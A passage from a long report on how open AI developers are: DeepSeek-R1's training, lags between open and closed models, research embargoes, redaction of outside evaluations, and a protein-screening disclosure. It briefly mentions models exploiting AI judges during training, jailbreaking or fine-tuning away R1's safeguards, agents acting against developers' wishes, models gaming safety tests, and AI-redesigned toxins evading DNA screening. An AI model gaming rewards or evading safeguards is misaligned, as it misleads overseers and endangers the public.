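The ranking of the factors is more reliable than the numbers. Black and colleagues documented that they used GPT-3's settings and depended on donated computing, so these facts do not rely on Cottier's judgement. The 8% figure is best read as evidence that the settings saved a modest part of the cost.

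### Cottier's forecasts, checked in 2026

Cottier estimated a 70% chance that the three leading language model developers would be more closed, on average, in each following year than in 2022. This prediction has largely come true. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training method in 2023, and Google DeepMind has reportedly embargoed some of its papers. Companies had already kept most of their best weights private in 2022, so the larger change has been in what they reveal about their methods. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, but they were not its strongest.

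Cottier also expected groups to keep reacting to secrecy by releasing open models for at least five years, until about the end of 2027. Cottier based this forecast on a 70% chance that at least one developer would stay within a year of the leaders and want to spread its work, and an 80% chance that frustration among poorer groups would persuade such a developer to help them. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 56%.

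Open releases have continued so far, including DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Semafor reported a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, which is well within Cottier's one-year limit and much shorter than the wait for an open GPT-3. Cottier's explanation is harder to confirm than the outcome, because a company may release weights to attract customers or weaken a competitor, even without requests from frustrated researchers.

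Cottier thought it more likely than not that this source of open models would shrink substantially after the five years. Either the leaders would be too far ahead and too secretive to copy, or the developers releasing their weights would decide that doing so had become too dangerous.

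## DeepSeek-R1 and the lag between closed and open models

OpenAI revealed much less about o1, its first "reasoning" model, than it had about GPT-3. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, it said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and leaves it to find a way of reaching them. It also reported that o1 did better with more training and more time to work on a problem. But OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning.

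The Chinese company DeepSeek offered a hosted preview of a similar model 69 days after OpenAI's preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview, DeepSeek released the weights of the finished model, R1, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper on 17 September 2025.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. One of them, R1-Zero, learned to reason without any worked solutions. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a language model it had already trained to predict text, and gave it questions whose answers a program could check. For a mathematics problem, the program compared the final answer with the correct one and awarded 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. For a coding problem, it ran the model's code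 on test cases. The model earned a further reward for clearly marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began, but DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. DeepSeek did not use a second AI model to judge answers to these questions because models in training learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each, and the algorithm gave every answer a score called its advantage:

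advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and leaving aside the reward for layout, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once. If all 16 answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The most useful questions are therefore ones it already answers correctly, but only some of the time.

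An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict how well each answer will turn out. GRPO does not need this network, so training takes less memory and compute. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work and try alternative approaches.

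R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek made R1 in four further stages:

1. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It collected about 600,000 correct, readable answers from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained on all of them.
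4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

These stages barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, but R1 was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions (83.3% against 46.6% on one test).

DeepSeek also distilled R1 by training smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the same 800,000 examples. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of that size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead scored only 47%. For a group with a small budget, R1's answers were therefore more useful than its training method, and anyone who had the weights could generate more answers. R1's licence allowed people to train other models on them, whereas OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to build competing models.

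### Open experiments within weeks

DeepSeek kept its full training data and training code private, and other researchers quickly began to rebuild the missing parts or test the method on a smaller scale.

| Project | First public | Starting point | Computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero (University of California, Berkeley) | 24 January 2025 | R1-Zero's recipe and a model with 3 billion parameters | Under $30 | The model learned to check and revise its attempts at a number puzzle |
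| Open-R1 (Hugging Face) | 28 January 2025 | R1's paper and weights | 512 chips to generate answers | About 220,000 mathematics problems with R1's worked answers |
| s1 (Stanford University and partners) | 31 January 2025 | 1,000 worked answers from a Google model | 26 minutes on 16 chips, under $50 | 57% on the 2024 AIME |

In TinyZero's puzzle, the model had to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. Models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to search for a solution, while one with 0.5 billion only guessed. PPO worked as well as GRPO, so the algorithm mattered less than a checkable reward and a good enough starting model. TinyZero confirmed that the recipe works cheaply on one narrow task, but it fell far short of reproducing R1.

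Open-R1 came closer to doing that. In February 2025 it published its collection of R1's answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them performed nearly as well as DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size.

The s1 team trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on examples from a hosted Google model that displayed its reasoning, so it did not need DeepSeek's paper. The team also found that adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to end its reasoning raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%, compared with about 45% for OpenAI's preview of o1. This shows that if OpenAI had displayed o1's reasoning, others could have used it to train competing models.

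The low costs are a little misleading, because all three projects relied on models that other companies had spent millions of dollars to train and then given away. These projects are late steps in the "diffusion cascade" that Rethink Priorities described.

### What peer review added

By the time Nature published the paper, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. If DeepSeek had kept everything private until then, the public would have gotten access almost eight months later. Peer review came too late to slow the spread of R1, and it made more information public.

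In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek described the model in less human-like language and added technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the results of safety tests. The reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics questions and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. DeepSeek also acknowledged that users could trick R1 into producing dangerous instructions or remove its protections by further training. It rated the model's safety as moderate and similar to that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

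The January paper did not give the cost or the hardware. According to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, the Nature version put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, using 512 NVIDIA H800 chips. DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on the main training of V3-Base, not counting earlier experiments. Turning V3-Base into a reasoning model therefore added about 5% to that cost.

The review also addressed OpenAI researchers' suspicion, raised in January, that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. It conceded that V3-Base was trained on web text that contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that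 other laboratories' replications suggested the method was good enough without such copying. DeepSeek's account is therefore plausible, but it could be confirmed only by examining the training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

### Measurements of the lag

Several organisations have tried to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general. Most start with an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index of difficult tests. The first closed model to score at least as well was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier.

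| Measured by | Period | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 5 to 22 months | Separate estimates for different tasks |
| Epoch AI | Up to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Index combining many tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | Its own cyber tests |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Index combining many tests |
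| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Its own cyber tests |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Cyber capabilities |

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of the lag between closed and open models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The estimate's wide range shows how much the lag depends on the task.

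Epoch AI now combines many tests in its Capabilities Index. The index assumes that each model has one general level of ability and each test has a difficulty, and it estimates both from the scores. In October 2025 Epoch found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points on the index. By May 2026 the lag was four months, or 8 points, which is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening.

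These averages don't show how uncertain the estimates for individual models are. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. But the range for Kimi's score is 148.4 to 159.3, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025. If Kimi's true score were near the bottom of its range, the lag would be more than eight months. Some of the error probably affects every model alike, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the ranges imply.

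The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

AISI then tested whether models could carry out a long attack unaided. In a simulated company network of about 20 machines, an attacker had to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The two exercises together give the range of four to seven months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse, falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not a leader in hacking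 even when it was new.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the long attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can train on questions from public tests, deliberately or by accident, which can raise their models' scores without making the models more useful. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public tests with eight whose questions are secret. Open models trailed closed models by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten months on the secret ones. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 and then grew. The analysis rests on about 110 scores, so its exact figures are less reliable than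 the difference between the two kinds of test.

An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. When GLM-5.2 scored 51, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long before GLM-5.2 a closed model had reached the same level, and does not predict how soon an open model will reach 60. AISI similarly warned that its results do not show whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

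Most tests also have a maximum score. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any such test, the difference between the richest developers' models and cheaper ones must eventually shrink to zero, even if the richest developers keep increasing their spending. Suppose a closed model gets 5% of questions wrong and an open one gets 20% wrong, and later they get 1% and 4% wrong. The difference has fallen from 15 points to 3, but the open model still makes four times as many mistakes. By one common estimate of how models improve with scale, just halving the number of mistakes takes about 90 times as much training computation.

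Whether this matters depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues argue that a programmer who gives AI short tasks and checks each result will notice less and less difference between the best model and a cheap one, while a programmer who wants it to work alone for as long as possible will keep gaining from the best model. Commey makes a similar point about security, where a model can adequately replace a stronger one for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion. A single figure for the lag cannot describe both tasks, and it is a poor guide to when attackers will catch up.

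### How much of the lag does publication explain?

OpenAI never published o1's training method, so publication cannot explain why DeepSeek caught up so fast. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning worked, and it already had GRPO, a strong base model and skilled engineers. On the day R1 was released, Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced a reasoning model trained in a similar way, so several groups were probably close to the idea. OpenAI's secrecy may have delayed DeepSeek by weeks or months, but by no more than the 130 days between the releases of o1 and R1.

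Publication matters more for what happened after R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models up to September 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that AI progress increasingly comes from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. When such a technique is as cheap as R1's, a published description saves an imitator a larger share of the total effort than publishing GPT-3's training settings did.

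Computing power still limits who can build the strongest models, but less strictly than the leaders' computing budgets suggest. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The model scored slightly higher on the index than Grok 4, a closed model from the US company xAI, about six and a half months later. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which it calls speculative, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 86 times as many as for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 used only about 11 times as many as Kimi K2.5 and scored a little higher than either model. Moonshot must have trained its model far more efficiently than xAI, but the scores do not show how much of that efficiency came from published methods, its own ideas or distillation.

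US companies attribute much of it to distillation. After OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic made wider accusations in early 2026 that Chinese developers were collecting large numbers of their models' answers to train rival models, in breach of their terms of use. The companies can see suspicious accounts in their own records, but outsiders cannot check those records or measure how much a rival's model improved as a result. The companies also have a commercial interest in the complaint, since it supports tighter restrictions on their competitors.

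If distillation is important, open models should be weakest at tasks where hosted models refuse to give full answers. There is some sign of this in hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has found that Chinese models consistently trail American ones in cyber capabilities, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for cyber capabilities in October 2026 than Epoch found for general ability in May, though the different tests and dates could also explain the longer lag.

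The evidence fits the view that leading rivals catch up mainly through their own research, computing power and perhaps distillation, so secrecy about methods delays them only briefly. Smaller groups seem to depend much more on what those rivals then publish, and would probably have taken longer to catch up if DeepSeek had been as secretive as OpenAI.

### Export rules that exempt public technology

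Export controls on AI technology often exempt whatever is already public. US export regulations generally do not cover technology or software published without limits on who may receive it. A US rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined partly as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted all open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. One company's open release could therefore have loosened the limits on its competitors. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

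China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of restricted models but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

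These exemptions are reasonable, because a licence requirement cannot delay foreigners who have already downloaded a model or read a paper. But they also encourage early publication. A Chinese company that expects its next model to need an export licence has a reason to release the weights before the final list appears. Under the US approach, a company would have this reason even after the list appears, because publishing a technology can itself remove it from control. The Chinese draft would also do little to prevent distillation, because a foreign developer could still collect a restricted model's answers through its website.

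## Google DeepMind's embargo and what AI companies withhold

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, built much of its reputation on its research papers. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory was now holding some of them back for six months. Staff said the aim was to protect Google from competitors, not to prevent misuse. Such delays might still slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but they also make a company's claims about its models harder to check.

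### The six-month embargo

The newspaper's account came from seven current and former research scientists at the company. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which carries a long extract from that account, the embargo covers "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often have to persuade several staff members that a paper is worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

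Some papers are never published, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* mentions ones with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that competitors win. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, Google DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. That research contained no Google secrets. A delay could have given OpenAI time to fix the weaknesses, or avoided a quarrel with OpenAI.

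These articles all repeat the Financial Times story, so they do not confirm it independently. But DeepMind defended the changes and did not deny them. According to Investing.com's summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the company said it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules would slow progress across the field (*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). She doubted that DeepMind would now share a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily. More than 2 million researchers have used AlphaFold2, which shows how much outsiders can gain from DeepMind's work. But the reported embargo concerns generative AI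 and might not cover a protein model.

DeepMind has also been slow to publish safety information. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that the delay was still causing complaints in August. Unlike the embargo, this delay did little to keep the capability from spreading, because the public could already use the model.

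### What other leading companies withhold

OpenAI left GPT-4's size and training method out of its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more, or whether either alone would have been enough.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also says it cannot share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

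Meta has been the most open of the large American companies, at least with its weights. But in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. He referred to safety, but Meta would also gain commercially from keeping its best models to itself.

These companies sometimes limit testing as well as publication. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). People in Britain feared that only the US government would be able to review the most advanced models. The US government had not published its framework for AI security, and organisations on both the left and right were asking it to.

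### How much AI start-ups publish

In a preprint posted in July 2026, John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford University, and his colleagues tried to measure how much AI companies contribute to the scientific literature. They identified all 317 private AI companies that had existed between 1998 and 2025 and had been worth more than $1 billion, then searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints whose first or corresponding author worked at one of them. Those positions usually go to whoever led the work, so the method leaves out papers to which a company made only a small contribution.

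Xu (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese newspaper report on the study, gives the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies that had never led a paper | More than half |
| Publications led by the companies | 2,077 |
| Of these, peer-reviewed | 1,389 |
| Of these, preprints | 688 |
| Share of all AI papers published in 2025 | About 0.1% |
| Share of citations going to the top 5% of companies | More than 90% |
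| Share of citations going to OpenAI | Nearly 40% |

The top 5% is about 16 companies, and even at these companies a few people do most of the publishing. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria.

Ioannidis sees a contradiction in companies that say they are transforming science but leave no scientific record that others can use to judge their claims. In 2015 he was the first to point out publicly that the blood-testing company Theranos had published no peer-reviewed research, and its technology later proved fraudulent. Users can test a chatbot more easily than patients could check a blood test, but they cannot check a company's account of how it trained the model or how much energy that took.

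Other researchers thought the result reflected commercial incentives. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that drug companies can patent what they publish, while AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, said that nobody pays Google for the parts of the transformer it patented. "The company's job is to advance money," he told the journal Science, in an article quoted on the blog Roughly Daily.

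The study did not count blog posts or technical reports published outside the scientific literature. This is a large gap, because many companies announce their models this way, sometimes with code or data. The count may have missed OpenAI's papers on its first GPT model and GPT-2, for example. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argued that where a company publishes matters less than whether it shares enough code, data or weights for others to verify the work and build on it.

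The study also excludes Google and Meta because it covers only start-ups. It is good evidence that most valuable AI start-ups contribute little to the formal literature, but its totals combine 28 years of publications, so they cannot show whether these companies have become more secretive.

### Control over what evaluators publish

Companies can let outsiders examine confidential information if the outsiders agree not to publish all of it. This should allow independent checks of safety claims without giving competitors the details. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them. OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later.

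On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the negotiations, that both companies had sought strict control over evaluators' reports until at least 5 October. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the story. The companies worried most about evaluators who work inside their offices and might take secrets to a rival. Proposals included having company staff watch these evaluators and forbidding them to work at two laboratories at once.

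Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say so if the cuts are large.

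This last condition is valuable because readers who are told that a report leaves something out know to be careful. A company that approves the whole report could also remove the evidence that anything is missing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, soon tested how well such an arrangement works. It studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI doing part of the research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

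The data included measurements from training, the computing power used for different kinds of work, and test scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

Readers cannot see most of the evidence behind that estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed more than half of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions and to say that Anthropic had cut material and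 whether its findings depended on the cuts. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic kept Amodei's promise in a narrow sense, because METR published its main findings. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might draw different conclusions from that evidence if they could see it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an example of what outsiders miss. Data on unreleased models contradict the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, which someone who looked only at public models could argue. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but regrets that they include the analysis of what might stop the acceleration. He suggests that Congress demand the full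 version, which would give elected officials the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* needed fewer important cuts. It examined the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four companies removed anything that mattered to the report's conclusions. The later assessment examined how fast a company was improving its models, a question that is hard to answer without describing the company's methods. Secrecy may therefore limit outsiders' knowledge most on this question.

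### Where the public and private versions differed

Some of the information AI companies withhold would not tell a competitor how to build anything. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

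The distinction mattered because Anthropic used an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Withholding the uncertainty affected how close Anthropic appeared to be to its threshold much more than what rivals could learn. Anthropic could reply that even the number helps rivals, since they can learn from it that using AI for research pays off. This is a weak reason to withhold the uncertainty, because the public version had already revealed that AI was speeding up research significantly.

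In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that confidential review cannot replace public evidence while the science is immature. An auditor can verify a claim in private if everyone agrees on how to judge it, but there is no agreed standard for judging the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may have taught the models to do well on the tests without making them safer. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that researchers need to see and criticise the evidence before they can develop good standards.

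Her argument doesn't require companies to publish everything. A company could publish its safety tests but withhold a training method that makes models cheaper, since the method may reveal little about whether the models are safe. Cases like METR's assessment are harder because the same data are relevant to both training methods and safety.

### Bostrom's case for and against openness

In 2017 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, published an influential account of this conflict, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He treated openness as several separate choices, because a developer can be open about its scientific ideas, code, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals.

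Bostrom thought more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term. One person can use an idea without using it up, so sharing it benefits more people at little extra cost. Others can also build on it without first repeating the work, which speeds progress. Openness may reduce a company's reward for inventing something, but companies have other reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers who want recognition.

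The longer-term argument concerns a race to build very advanced AI. If the leading developer is 12 months ahead and needs six months to make its system safe, it can do the work and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to three months, the same work would put it three months behind a competitor that skips it. Sharing science or code can therefore make it harder for the leader to do safety work without losing its lead, even if every published paper is harmless on its own.

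This seems to conflict with *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which found that laboratories have no reason to race if they publish everything immediately. But in that model, nobody can gain a lead. Bostrom's worry applies when developers share enough to stay close but can still win by being slightly faster, which is much more like the current situation.

Secrecy is also dangerous in this account. A developer that keeps a long lead could use it for safety work, but it could also gain great economic or political power and use it for its own benefit. Openness makes such a monopoly less likely, but it may produce several powerful developers who find it hard to agree on limits.

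Bostrom was more confident about sharing safety techniques and goals, which is plausibly good in both the short and long term. An embargo that treated a safety technique like any other commercially useful idea would lose that benefit.

### Can an embargo for profit make AI safer?

Companies that embargo papers for commercial reasons hold back different papers than companies that do so for safety, although the two kinds of embargo can look identical to outsiders. The table compares what a company would do if it cared only about profit with what it would do if it cared only about safety.

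| Paper | For profit | For safety |
|---|---|---|
| A much cheaper way to train models | Hold back | Perhaps hold back, since it would help every developer |
| A test on which the company's model does badly | Hold back | Publish, after fixing any dangerous flaw |
| A way to get past many companies' safeguards | Publish if it brings prestige | Hold back until the companies can respond |
| A technique that makes models safer | Hold back if it helps sales | Publish |

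The two motives overlap at most in the first row. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish unfavourable comparisons belongs in the second row, where commercial secrecy keeps information from customers and regulators who could use it.

The right length for an embargo also depends on its purpose, so six months would suit a commercial or safety embargo only by chance. A commercial embargo can end when the idea no longer gives the company an advantage. A safety embargo should last until defenders are ready, which might take two weeks for a software flaw and years for a problem with no known solution.

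How much a six-month embargo delays other people depends on how soon they would get the idea anyway. If a rival laboratory would discover it in four months, the embargo delays the rival by at most four months. That is realistic for a strong competitor, since DeepSeek needed little longer to follow o1 with R1. A university group that would need two years to find the idea alone is delayed by the full six months, unless the rival publishes first. Even without an embargo, people who need a finished program would have to wait for someone to turn the paper into one.

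During those months, the company can keep using the result. A delay therefore slows the spread of a capability without necessarily slowing its development. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar point about the Ioannidis study. Xu reports that she thinks both open and secret research can speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems. In Bostrom's terms, an embargo improves safety only if the company uses part of its extra lead to make its systems safer, which a rule about papers does not require.

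Embargoes also do not stop employees from taking unpublished knowledge to their next job. Some of GPT-3's creators, for example, could do this when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic. A contract may forbid sharing documents or code, but a ban on using experience is much harder to enforce.

The embargo may encourage researchers to leave, because they rely on publications for recognition and future jobs. Most of those who leave will probably go to well-funded competitors. Academics, small non-profits and others who might check the company's claims can rarely match the salaries these competitors pay, so they have to wait for the paper.

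## A protein-screening study with restricted data and code

Google DeepMind's reported embargo withholds a whole paper from everyone for six months. A team led by Microsoft let anyone read its study of AI and biological security, but restricted the sensitive data and code to approved people. Science published the study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, on 2 October 2025.

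Researchers who want to test a new protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist supplier. Many suppliers check the customer's identity and use software to flag orders that could produce a dangerous toxin or part of a virus. Wittmann and colleagues found that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software often missed them. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would be harmful.

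### From private warning to publication

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, found the weakness in autumn 2023 while preparing an example for a workshop. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they first asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test their own screening. They then showed a report to a few trusted people, including US officials. Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, told them they probably should not distribute the report, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

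Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and copied the way software companies handle a "zero day", a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. A small group of suppliers, software makers and biosecurity specialists worked on a fix confidentially. Four of the authors described the order of events on a Microsoft Research podcast.

| Date | Step | Who was told |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tests at two suppliers; internal report dated 27 October | The suppliers, some officials and a few workshop participants |
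| Within about two weeks of the discovery | First fix | Makers of the main screening systems |
| About July 2024 | Notice of the weakness, with details of the improved software | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries |
| December 2024 | Preprint with sensitive details left out | Everyone |
| October 2025 | Paper in Science | Everyone, with some data and code for approved users only |

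The first fix was quick because it dealt with a single toxin. The team then tested 72 proteins to see whether the fix worked more generally, and the software makers improved it. The final version caught almost all the potentially hazardous designs, according to The Tech.

Deciding what to publish took much longer than fixing the software. Wittmann recalled that the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what it could include. The Science paper appeared 706 days after the internal report.

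Private notice suited this problem well. The main defenders were a few dozen companies that already met in one consortium, and a software update could protect all of a supplier's orders at once. Shevlane and Dafoe expect disclosure to help defenders under similar conditions. It also made sense to tell the companies together, because different screening tools tend to share the same weaknesses, as Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi point out in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*. If one supplier had announced its own fix, it could have drawn attention to a gap its competitors had not yet closed.

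The notice could not protect against orders placed with suppliers that do not screen. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) described most screening as still voluntary and uneven. Microsoft supports a bill in the US Senate that would make screening compulsory. Until such rules exist, anyone whose order is refused can look for a less careful supplier.

### What is restricted, and who decides

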